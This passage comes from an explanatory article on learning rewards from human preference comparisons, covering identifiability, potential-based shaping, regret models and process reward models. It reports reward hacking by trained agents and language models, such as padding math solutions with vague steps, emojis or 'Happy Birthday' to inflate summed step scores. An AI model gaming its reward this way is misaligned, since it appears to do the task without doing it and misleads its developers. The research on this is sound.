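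The experiments with human raters provide better evidence of means being learned as ends, although the raters were told to judge only what they could see. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, which produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. Rating errors, at 5% to 10%, explain part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge. In Beamrider, human choices worked better than the program's, and the researchers suspect that the raters' implicit hints helped.

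Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. With regular new comparisons, people or the program could rank a loophole lower once the agent began to use it. This works well when the reward model has simply assigned reward to the wrong behavior. It is less reassuring when the choices themselves follow V. The one-step theorem already assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind would teach the learner the same wrong reward.

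### Step-by-step scores for language models

Language models now provide a cleaner example, in which engineers build the estimate of future success themselves. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. Engineers can use the scores to help choose among finished solutions or as extra reward while a model trains.

Having human annotators label each step as right or wrong is expensive. A common alternative, described in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), is to stop after a given step, have a language model complete the solution N times, and count how many completions reach the correct answer. If K of them do, the score is K/N, which estimates V for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise notes that these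 labels measure the prospect of a correct answer, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct.

Such a score depends on which model writes the completions and how their results are combined into a label, and it need not involve any human beliefs. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a "hard" version, which marks a step as correct if at least one completion succeeds. If each of eight completions has only a 20% chance of success, the step is marked correct 83% of the time.

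*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this hard version with eight completions. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the completions, but the model trained in the main comparison had 1.5 billion, so the labels reflected a stronger model's chances of solving the problem. Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and added its score for each step, at most 1, to the reward of 5 for a correct final answer.

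Under this arrangement, a promising partial solution is like the intermediate state in the three-state example. The model can give its final answer only once, but it can keep extending a partial solution up to the length limit. Five or six extra steps with scores near 1 are worth as much as solving the problem.

The trained model exploited this. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote a few vague steps, such as "Understand pattern", that scored above 0.9. Later it added steps consisting of an emoji or a single word, and its total return reached 146.42. The reward model gave some of this filler only 0.12 to 0.20, and these low scores reflected that the solution was going badly. But the scores were still positive and were added together, so every extra step increased the total return.

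Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Correct final answer | 30.58 |
| Correct answer plus summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Correct answer plus clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.68 |
| Correct answer plus clipping and Delta | 31.44 |

They took the 11.16 after the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got even worse in later passes. Normalising the scores only delayed the problem. Accuracy was 29.66 after two passes and 12.36 after five.

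### Adding up scores for correctness

Summing scores causes trouble even when they do not measure future success. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on human labels of whether each reasoning step was correct. When they summed its scores to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training.

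The resulting model planned without solving the problem. Introductory "thinking" steps tended to score well, while attempts at a calculation risked a negative score, so summing the scores rewarded more planning and fewer calculations. To remedy this, Cheng and colleagues judged a solution by its worst step. Extra good steps then add nothing, and a solution's value stays within the range of a single step's score.

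With this rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved model's reported average was 49.3, but the five listed benchmark scores average 48.3, the same as for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Training with the step scores was faster, matching that model's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

At around step 270, the model began exploiting the reward model again by answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scored each step without information about whether more steps followed, and it did not penalize polite remarks. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Two other starting models also improved, by 2 to 3 points.

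### Paying for progress

The remedies that Gao and colleagues tried also limit how much reward extra steps can add. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a good step gets no reward and a bad one gets a negative reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. If a solution has three steps scoring 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, followed by a final answer, the rewards are −0.2, −0.2, 0.9 and 0. These add up to 0.5, the score of the first step, however many steps come after it. The reward for a correct answer is added separately.

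The negative reward for an improving step does not penalize it overall, because training credits a step with all the reward from that point on. From the second step onwards, the rewards add up to 0.7, which is the second step's own score. Under Delta, a model can still gain a little by choosing a first step that scores well, whether or not it leads to a correct answer. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, Delta improved accuracy by only 0.1 points and the combination by only 0.9. The main benefit of these remedies was preventing the collapse.

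*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If the reward were instead the chance of success after the step, a blunder that lowers that chance from 0.9 to 0.8 would earn more than a breakthrough that raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. Rewarding the change gives the blunder −0.1 and the breakthrough +0.4.

This is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Marklund and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. It adds the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

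$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. In the three-state example, with no discounting and Φ = V\*, an agent that stays in the intermediate state gains 18.63 − 18.63 = 0 from this term and still pays the cost of 1. The trap disappears. Because the added terms cancel along the way, even a badly mistaken Φ leaves the best policies unchanged, though it may slow learning.

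*Length Value Model* (2026) sets out two conditions for this guarantee in language models. The reward and the added term must use the same discount factor, and Φ must stay fixed while the policy trains. But an estimate of future success usually depends on the policy, and if developers keep updating the estimate during training, the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up exact neutrality by discounting longer stretches of reasoning more heavily. For example, a stretch that makes no progress and leaves Φ at 0.8 loses 0.08 in reward if its discount factor is 0.9. *SHAPE* includes a proof that correct solutions still earn more in total than incorrect ones.

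Another way to avoid rewarding length is to count only one score per solution. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses the final step's score for a reward model that estimates the chance of success, and the lowest score for one that identifies the first error. Estimates of future success are now also used for longer tasks outside mathematics. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a reward model for language-model agents to predict, after each action, the chance of eventual success, and combines this prediction with a measure of progress between steps.

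All these fixes require the engineer to know that the score is an estimate of future success. An engineer who has computed a chance of success can reward only changes in it, or use it as the reward once, at the end. But a reward function fitted to human choices gives a single number for each state that combines the person's goals and expectations, so the engineer does not know which part to subtract.

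## What choices can and cannot reveal about goals

When an engineer cannot separate goals from expectations in a set of choices, collecting more choices sometimes helps. Suppose the true gap between two clips' scores is 1, so a person picks the better clip 73% of the time. With 100 answers, a learner can place the gap only between about 0.6 and 1.5. With 10,000, it can narrow the range to between 0.96 and 1.04.

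If two reward functions predict the same choice probabilities for every question the engineer asks, more answers cannot tell them apart. A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would recover it, up to differences that do not matter for the purpose. For example, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, so a learner that only needs the best policy can ignore that difference.

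Knox and colleagues define when a choice model is identifiable. They imagine that people compare every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, infinitely many times. The model is identifiable if every reward function and discount factor that fits those answers best has the same best policies as the true ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead defines when data are sufficient for a given purpose, which is when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. The same ambiguity can therefore be harmless if a robot stays in one building but serious if it moves to another.

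### Gaps that remain when nobody looks ahead

Knox and colleagues prove that people's choices between clips can fail to determine the best policy, even if people judge the clips exactly as the standard method assumes, by partial return.

Choices can reveal too little about a person's goals when the person never makes mistakes. For example, a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the robot should take the safe action. In both cases, a person who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss. These choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another, which the robot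 must know to decide whether to gamble.

The frequency of a person's mistakes reveals those distances. Under the logistic rule, a person wrongly picks the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the reward for winning is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. The reward is then identifiable, though hardly practical to learn. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the person would pick the winning clip 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and about a thousand answers would usually be enough to tell the two apart. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, but they warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a tenth of all answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, then with the original rewards the person picks the safe clip 5.0015% of the time when the reward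 for winning is 11 and 5.0111% when it is 9. A small error in the assumed share of random answers would hide that difference.

Marklund and Van Roy point out that distances can also be learned from long trajectories, because these can contain the same gamble many times. If the robot could gamble twice, a person could compare a clip of one win and one loss with a clip of two safe steps. The first clip totals +1 or −1, depending on the prize, so even a perfectly consistent person's choice would reveal which total is correct. In Knox and colleagues' example, the robot gets only one try, so no such clip exists.

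The problem can arise even without randomness. Suppose a robot can leave a room by one step with a penalty of 10 or by a detour of two steps with equal penalties. The detour is better if the penalty is 4 per step and worse if it is 6. If every clip is one step long, a perfectly consistent person always prefers a detour step to the one-step exit, so their answers are the same in both cases. For clips of any fixed length, Knox and colleagues construct a detour that is one step longer than the clips.

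Tasks that can end at different times create a different problem, which noise does not solve. As in the delivery game, comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step, and the wrong constant can make an agent avoid finishing. The constant does no harm if all runs last equally long or if no run ever ends. Knox and colleagues suspect this is part of why engineers often force all runs to have the same length. Comparing clips of different lengths also solves the problem, because it can reveal the constant. For example, a person choosing between one ordinary step and two picks the single step 73% of the time if each step has a reward of −1, and 27% of the time if each has a reward of +1.

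Comparisons between single-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor γ, because discounting affects only later steps. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 5 now or a reward of 10 five steps later. The later reward is worth 5.9 now if γ = 0.9, so the robot should wait, but only 3.3 if γ = 0.8, so it should take the 5. Developers of language models usually treat a whole response as one step, so their comparisons contain no information about γ. This hardly matters while the episode ends with the response, but a developer who reuses the reward model to train a system for long conversations has to choose γ on other grounds.

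Knox and colleagues also prove that choices following their regret model avoid all these gaps, but the model requires the person to know more.

### When people do look ahead

Now suppose that people choose by bootstrapped return, and the learner knows this. It tries to recover both r and V, without assuming that V is accurate. With unlimited data and the logistic rule, it can calculate the exact gap between two clips' scores from the choice probability p, as ln(p/(1 − p)). How much these gaps reveal depends on which clips people compare:

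| Clips compared | What the answers determine |
|---|---|
| Same end state, different lengths | Rewards, except for steps that end the run; no values |
| One step with a certain outcome | Only the sum of the step's reward and the next state's value |
| Same start state, different lengths | Rewards, up to a potential-based shaping term |
| Different starts and lengths, including single states | Rewards exactly; values up to a constant |

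Marklund and Van Roy state that values cancel when clips share an end state, and credit Knox and colleagues with noticing this earlier. A proof by Skalse and colleagues for partial return works the same way as the argument for the last row. The other results are short calculations that readers can check by substitution.

### Clips that end in the same place

If both clips end in state s_T, V(s_T) appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, one robot walks from cell 1 through cell 2 to cell 3, and another walks from cell 2 to cell 3. The first clip has one extra step, so its score is lower by 1. Whether the person thinks the corridor has walls or wraps around does not affect this difference, because whatever they expect from cell 3 applies to both robots. In the same way, the reward of any step that is followed by another equals the score of a clip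 that begins with that step minus the score of the same clip without it.

However, these comparisons can fail to reveal what the person wants most. The run ends at the treasure, so every clip of at least one step that ends there contains exactly one step into the treasure. When two such clips are compared, both include the prize of 10, so it cancels. Clips that end anywhere else do not include the prize.

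With a single treasure, this gap matters little, because the penalty for each step is enough to favor heading for the only exit. But if there is a second treasure worth 4 at the left end of the corridor, comparisons between clips that end in the same place can never show that the person prefers the treasure on the right. To reveal that preference, the person has to compare a run that ends at one treasure with a run that ends at the other. Their answer is independent of their beliefs only if they expect nothing to happen after either run ends.

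### One certain step

If every clip is one step long and each action has a certain outcome, the score is r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state. For any function D of the state,

$$r(s,a) + V(s') = \big[\,r(s,a) - D(s')\,\big] + \big[\,V(s') + D(s')\,\big]$$

So the reward function r − D with the value function V + D predicts every choice as well as r with V does. The learner can shift any amount between how much the person likes entering a state and what the person expects after it.

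The person who believes that the corridor wraps around gives cell 0 a value of 9. Setting D = −V moves all of this value into the reward, so the learned reward for stepping into cell 0 becomes −1 + 9 = 8 and the learned value of being there becomes 0. A robot trained on this reward would go to cell 0 and bump into the wall forever, gaining 8 points each time. A similar failure occurs even when the person's map is correct. Someone who knows about the walls gives cell 6 a value of 9, and a robot trained on the same kind of reward would pace between cells 5 and 6 and never take the treasure.

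The robot can step left or right from seven of the corridor's cells, which makes 14 unknown rewards. Eight cells also have unknown values, bringing the total to 22 unknowns. There are only 14 one-step clips, and comparisons reveal only differences between their scores, so even unlimited data can provide at most 13 independent facts about these 22 unknowns.

Unreliable wheels would help the learner separate rewards from values. Suppose going right from cell 2 usually leads to cell 3 but sometimes leaves the robot in place. If the reward depends only on the state and action, clips of the two outcomes have the same reward, and the choice between them reveals V(3) − V(2). The same comparison in other cells links the values of the whole corridor. The learner can then only add one constant to all values and shift all rewards by a constant, as with equal-length clips under partial return. This fails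 if the person cares about the outcome of the step itself, for instance because they dislike watching the wheels slip. The reward can then differ between the two outcomes, and the learner again cannot separate it from the value.

### Clips that start in the same place

For clips of any length that share a start state, replace the reward of each step by r(s, a) + Φ(s) − Φ(s′), where Φ is any function of the state, and replace V by V + Φ. The new score of a clip is

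$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t+1})\,\big] + V(s_T)+\Phi(s_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) + \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate Φ terms cancel, as the intermediate values did in cumulative advantage, and Φ(s_T) cancels against the change in V. Only Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for both clips, so no choice between them can reveal which Φ the learner has added.

This ambiguity resembles the one for single steps, but it does much less harm. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes partial return, which amounts to setting every value to zero. The reward function that fits perfectly is then r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), where V is the person's own value function. For the person who believes that the corridor wraps around, the values of cells 0 to 7 are 9, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 0. From cell 1, the learned reward is 0 for a step left and −2 for a step right, so it reflects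 the person's false belief.

The robot still heads for the treasure. If it walks right from cell 1, it gets −2, −2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of −4. If it goes left, it gets 0 for the first step, then −1 for every bump into the wall, or −2 for turning back. The total for walking right is the true return, 4, minus the value the person gave to cell 1, 8. Every route from cell 1 to the treasure loses the same 8 points, so the routes are ranked correctly.

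The added term is the potential-based shaping of the previous section, with −Φ as the potential. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the corridor result holds in general. Adding Φ(s) − Φ(s′) raises the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. They also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may produce a worse policy in some environment.

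In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora offers an intuition for why shaping is safe. For several standard learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different guesses about how good each action is. A person's mistaken belief then acts like a poor first guess, which the learner corrects with experience.

An accurate V might even speed up learning. Ng and his co-authors suggested using the optimal value function as a potential, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this is circular, because one needs the solution to find it. A person's choices could provide a rough version of that function without the problem having to be solved first.

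### When shaping stops being harmless

Choice data do not ensure that the guarantee's conditions hold. Klassen (2016) states in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, for tasks without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state and Φ must be zero there. A robot in the corridor can avoid the end state by bumping into a wall forever, but it then loses 1 unit of reward at every step, and a finite Φ cannot offset a loss that grows without limit.

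Suppose the corridor has a door at the left end that stops the run without a prize. Let Φ be −20 for the state beyond the door and 0 everywhere else. The learned reward for stepping through the door is then −1 + 20 = 19, and the learned value of what lies beyond is −20, as if the person loved going through the door but dreaded what follows. This learned reward and value fit comparisons from a shared start as well as the true ones do. But the robot's run stops at the door, so its total includes the 19 and not the −20. From cell 1, leaving by the door earns 18 in learned reward, compared with 4 for reaching the treasure.

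The learner can rule this out by fixing the value of every end state at zero, but this assumes the person also believes that nothing follows an end state. If the person imagines another treasure beyond the door, the learner will add the value of that treasure to the reward for going through the door.

Discounting can do similar damage when people add up rewards without it but the engineer trains the policy with it. In the corridor with walls, suppose Φ is −100 in cell 0 and 0 elsewhere. Entering cell 0 now gives a reward of 99, and leaving it gives −101. Without discounting, a robot that enters cell 0 loses the extra 100 points when it leaves for the treasure. With γ = 0.9, it can gain 99 at once and stay at the wall forever. Staying there subtracts 9 in total, for a return of 90, while going straight to the treasure from cell 1 returns only about 1.2. If people's scores, the fitted model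 and the policy training all use the same γ, the ambiguous term becomes Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which is safe again.

The reward function must also be able to represent the added term, which depends on both the state the robot leaves and the state it enters. In the three-state example from the previous section, people compared single steps from a shared start, and two learned rewards fit their choices equally well. The first is r(s) + V(s′) − V(s), which gives an agent the true reward of −1 for each step it stays in the intermediate state. The second is V(s′), which gives the agent 18.63 for each such step. Marklund and colleagues gave their learner a reward function that depends on a single state, so it could represent only the second, harmful reward.

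A learner that assumes partial return has a related difficulty if actions have uncertain outcomes and its reward depends only on the state and action. It cannot include V(s′) in the reward of an action that can lead to different states, so no reward function fits all the choices. The reward function that fits best then depends on which clips the engineer shows most often. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with one action worth 0 and another worth 0.5. If the clip of the first action ends in a state worth 1 and the clip of the second ends in a state worth −1, the person will tend to prefer the first. If people see that pair often enough, the learner will wrongly rank the first action above the second.

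A less flexible reward function can help a learner that fits r and V together. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting a reward function to fewer inputs can only reduce the ambiguity. In the corridor with unreliable wheels, if the reward depends only on the state and action, Φ must be a constant, which cancels out of the reward.

### Adding single states

Marklund and Van Roy count a single state as a partial trajectory with no steps. It contains no reward, so its bootstrapped return is the state's value, V(s). Asking which of two cells the robot should be in therefore reveals the difference between the cells' values. The person who believes the corridor wraps around picks cell 0 over cell 3 with probability 0.95, and the person who believes it has walls does so with probability 0.05.

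Next, compare a step that ends in s′ with the single state s′:

$$\big[\,r(s,a) + V(s')\,\big] - V(s') = r(s,a)$$

Stepping into a cell and simply being in it differ only in the reward of that step. Both people have a 0.27 probability of choosing a step into cell 0 over simply being in cell 0, which shows that the step has a reward of −1. The same comparison for the treasure shows that stepping into it has a reward of 9, the only reward that longer clips with a shared end could not determine.

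There are now 22 clips in the corridor, 14 with one step and eight with none, and their scores provide 21 independent differences. These determine the 14 rewards and the values of seven cells relative to the eighth. The learner can still add the same number to all the values without changing the rewards. So it does not need long clips, as long as the logistic rule holds and it can measure the differences. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem covers people who choose without noise.

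Skalse and colleagues prove a parallel result for people who judge by partial return. A clip with no steps scores 0, so comparing it with a one-step clip reveals the exact reward of that step. Comparing all possible clips therefore determines the reward of every step that can happen. If people compare only complete, endless runs from the usual start states, their choices do not determine a shaping term or the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. The potential Φ in the shaping term must be equal in all the start states, because some of these runs start in different states.

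The exact recovery depends on the person scoring clips by bootstrapped return. In the delivery game, players also seemed to subtract part of the value of the start state. If a person subtracts a fraction w of it, the learner will fit their choices perfectly with the wrong reward, namely

$$r(s,a) + w\,\big[\,V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

and a value function of (1 − w)V. With w at one half, the believer in the wrap-around corridor seems to find a step left from cell 1 cheaper than a step right, at 0.5 against 1.5. This error is again potential-based shaping, so the best policies survive it under the same conditions as before.

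### Using the reward somewhere else

A learned reward may have to work in an environment with different transition probabilities. The shaping term is still harmless there if the reward function accounts for the next state, because the term cancels along any path. Other ambiguities in the reward can cause errors when the transition probabilities change.

The earlier gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. If people judge the decision to gamble and ignore how it turned out, as in the regret model, their choices depend on the gamble's average reward of 0.5. A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average, so it fits their choices equally well. But if the chance of winning drops to 40%, the true average falls to −1.6, while the average under the learned reward is still positive, at 0.4. A robot that learned this reward would therefore keep gambling.

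Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. Suppose the data depend only on the average reward of each action, as any data derived from Q-values do. Then, for every action whose transition probabilities change in a new environment, the learned reward can have any average there. The result requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. Choices between clips by partial return or bootstrapped return avoid this problem because the person responds to the outcome in the clip and can reveal that a win is worth 11 and not 1.

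### Savage and Aumann

Economists and statisticians faced an older form of this problem in the theory of choice under uncertainty. The statistician Leonard Savage represented goals by a utility function and beliefs by a person's own probabilities. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Savage made a compelling case in 1954 that people should behave as though their beliefs were such probabilities. In his theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the probability of each state of the world by the utility of what they would get in that state, and adding the results. If a person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, one can recover both their probabilities and their utilities from those choices.

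This recovery assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) objects that utility may depend on the state. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if it stays dry. They may think rain has a 50% chance, or they may think it has a 25% chance but need the money three times as much when it rains, because they work outdoors and lose a day's pay. Since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1, they would make the same bets on the weather in either case.

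Here an observer can move any factor between probability and utility without changing their product, just as the learner that saw only single steps could move any amount between reward and value without changing their sum. Bets with known odds do not separate probability from utility on their own. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes a theory in which each state of the world leads to a lottery with known chances, and each state can have its own utility function. Choices among those lotteries show how much more someone likes one prize than another when it rains, but not how much more they need money in the rain than in dry weather.

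Partial trajectories can help separate goals from beliefs because the same step can appear in many clips, with the same future after it. A person's actions alone don't offer this advantage, since an action need not show whether its outcome pleased them. But using partial trajectories this way requires an assumption similar to the one Aumann questioned. Marklund and Van Roy take it as an axiom that a reward function over states and actions expresses the person's goals, and they suggest deriving their axioms from more basic ones in the spirit of Savage. Under the axiom about reward, a step has the same reward whatever the person expects to follow. But someone might mind each step less when they believe there is a treasure at the end of the walk. Comparing clips with a shared end would then give a step penalty of perhaps 0.5 for an optimist and 1 for a pessimist, and the learner would record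 a difference in belief as a difference in goals.

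## Treating choices as judgments of decision quality

People comparing two clips may be judging how well each robot acted, regardless of the reward it collected or the state it ended in. Knox and colleagues built their regret model on this idea, and the model described choices in the delivery game better than partial return did. If people choose this way, a learner can find a good policy without separating their goals from their expectations, because their choices already rank the actions. But that ranking depends on what people believe the actions will do.

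### Good decisions and good luck

Buying a lottery ticket is Knox and colleagues' example of a bad decision that can turn out well. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the best decision is to keep the money. A person might see any of three clips:

| Clip | Partial return | Deterministic regret | General regret |
|---|---|---|---|
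| Buys a ticket and wins | 998 | −998 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Keeps the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial return rates the winning ticket as far better. So does the deterministic form of regret, which is the value of the start state minus the bootstrapped return. Lower regret is better, and zero is supposed to mean faultless play, yet the winning ticket's regret is below zero.

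The general form corrects for luck, meaning the amount by which the outcome of a step beat the average for that action:

$$\underbrace{V_*(s)-\big[r+V_*(s')\big]}_{\text{deterministic regret}}+\underbrace{\big[r+V_*(s')\big]-Q_*(s,a)}_{\text{luck}}=V_*(s)-Q_*(s,a)$$

The winner's luck is 999 and the loser's is −1, so both buyers have a regret of 1. They made the same mistake, while the person who kept the money didn't make a mistake.

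We don't yet know whether people are this forgiving. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they judge. They suggest using the deterministic form for people who judge outcomes, even when chance is involved, because its score includes the effects of luck and still counts the values of the start and end states.

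### From a ranking of clips to the best policies

The previous section listed several ways in which choices based on partial return can fail to reveal the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret avoid them all. Regret is never negative, and a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is a best action. Suppose people compare every pair of clips of some fixed length an unlimited number of times, and a learned reward function predicts all their choice probabilities. The learned function must then rank the clips in the same order as the true reward function, with the same clips at the top. Those clips contain all the best actions in every state, which is enough information to determine the best policies.

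The argument depends only on which clip has lower regret. People can make almost any kind of error, or none, as long as they pick that clip more than half the time. In the earlier gamble, a person who never errs and judges by partial return gives the same answers whether a win is worth 11 or 9. If the same person judges by regret, they prefer both gambling clips, including the one that shows a loss, to the safe clip when a win is worth 11, and they prefer the safe clip when a win is worth 9.

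In simulations where each model learned from choices that followed its own rule, the regret model did better than the partial return model. With 30 comparisons, regret produced near-optimal policies on 83 of 100 randomly generated deterministic grids, and partial return did so on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, regret succeeded on 96 and partial return on 91. Knox and colleagues also built grids with gambling cells. When a gamble was equally likely to gain 1,000 or lose 50, regret led to near-optimal policies on all ten grids and partial return on none. These results show how much people's choices would reveal if they followed each rule, but not whether people follow either rule.

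In the same simulations, learning with the regret model from partial-return choices worked less well than learning with the partial-return model from regret-based choices. Marklund and Van Roy give an example of the first mismatch with two states, one good and one bad. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving gives zero reward, but moving leads to the bad state, where every step gives a reward of -1. Someone who judges single steps by partial return will slightly prefer the clip of moving. A learner that assumes regret infers that moving is the right decision, and its agent leaves the good state.

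Fitting the model also takes a lot of computation. Regret depends on V\* and Q\*, which change whenever the learner adjusts its guess at the reward, so in principle it has to solve the whole task again each time. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies, 70 for the delivery game, and calculating the average number of coins, roadblocks and other features each would encounter. The learner could then quickly estimate every policy's value under any guess at the reward and treat the best policy as optimal. To keep the test fair, they removed any policy that was optimal for the true rewards. Fitting was still slow, and the loss would fall and then spike, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss. This was manageable with six reward weights to learn on a ten-by-ten grid, but they expect fitting to be harder in complex tasks.

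### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most engineers fit a model that assumes people choose by partial return, so it matters what the model learns if people are judging decisions instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that both choice models score a clip by adding up one number per step, and the standard algorithm finds the numbers that fit people's choices. Those numbers are rewards if people choose by partial return, but advantages if they choose by regret. In the second case, an engineer who trains a policy on them is using advantage as if it were reward.

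With exact advantages, this does no harm. Advantages are never above 0, so an agent can collect at most 0 from any state, and it does this by always taking a best action. In the corridor with walls, a step right scores 0, a step left scores −2 and a bump into the left wall scores −1. A robot that maximises its total score walks straight to the treasure whatever the discount factor γ, so it no longer matters that γ cannot be inferred from single-step comparisons.

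Advantage may even be easier to learn from than the true reward. Adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward, with V\* as the potential, gives the advantage, so the agent can tell immediately after each step whether it made a mistake. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grids with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Q-learning learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated choices than from the true reward, and faster still from exact advantages. They suggest this may be why the partial-return model works so well in practice despite describing people badly.

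### Profitable loops

The most dangerous error in estimated advantages is a constant added to every step, which spoiled the first batch of delivery-game answers. If the constant is 0.5 in the corridor, a step right scores 0.5 and a step left scores −1.5. Pacing right and left loses 1 per round trip, so the robot still heads for the treasure. If the constant is 1.2, the scores become 1.2 and −0.8. Each round trip then earns 0.4, so the robot can earn more by pacing forever than by reaching the treasure.

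Knox and colleagues call any stretch that begins and ends in the same state a loop. If the scores along the best loop add up to a positive total, an agent that treats the scores as reward never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always finishes, even in a task where the best policy is to carry on indefinitely. In 1,080 runs on grids of at most ten cells, they compared such agents with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two did equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better, and in the other two both were nearly optimal. They could not explain what makes the best loop's total positive or negative.

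The proposed correction treats a finished run as if it continued. After the end, the agent stays in an extra state where every step has a reward of 0, and the engineer includes clips that extend into this state. A person who judges decisions has no reason to prefer a best action to one of these empty steps, since neither is a mistake. The learner therefore has to give them about the same score, which pulls the score of the best action in each state towards 0.

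On 30 random grids, the correction moved these scores closer to 0, and more so with more data, though never all the way. Without it, agents that used the scores as reward did badly. (One caption credits the improvement to the other kind of agent, but the text, the appendix and the theory all suggest that its labels are swapped.) Knox and colleagues warn that even with the correction, the learned scores often give an agent an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing. The correction also assumes that people see no value in the time after a run. Knox and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that someone might be glad a robot has finished because it is then free to do something else.

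### Acting on the advantage directly

An agent can avoid loops by acting greedily, which means taking the action with the highest learned advantage in its current state, without adding up advantages across steps. Adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change which action it takes. For example, if two actions have advantages of 0 and −2, adding 1.2 makes them 1.2 and −0.8, and the first is still higher. The agent also doesn't need a second stage of training, so it doesn't have to make harmful mistakes while it learns. Knox and colleagues consider this simpler and better than using advantage as reward, if people do choose by regret.

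If people choose by partial return, the learned numbers are rewards and a greedy agent is short-sighted. In the corridor, every ordinary step earns −1 in either direction, so the robot has no reason to go right until it is next to the treasure. An engineer could also subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, which makes the best one exactly 0. On 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two kinds of agent. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can change the best policies if the numbers are rewards. Adding up the scores is safer for an engineer who does not know which rule people follow.

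Greedy action also relies on the person imagining perfect play after each action. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, with a correct map, using advantages as reward ranks policies correctly, whichever policy the advantages are measured against. Greedy action has no such guarantee. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 3 and stop, or enter a room where one button gives a reward of 10 and the other −6. A person who expects the robot to choose at random values the room at 2 and the start at 2.5. Taking the 3 then has an advantage of 0.5 and entering the room −0.5, so a greedy robot takes the 3. But pressing the button worth 10 has an advantage of 8, so a robot that maximizes the sum of advantages enters the room and presses it, for a total advantage of −0.5 + 8 = 7.5 and a reward of 10.

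### Reading language-model training as learning advantage

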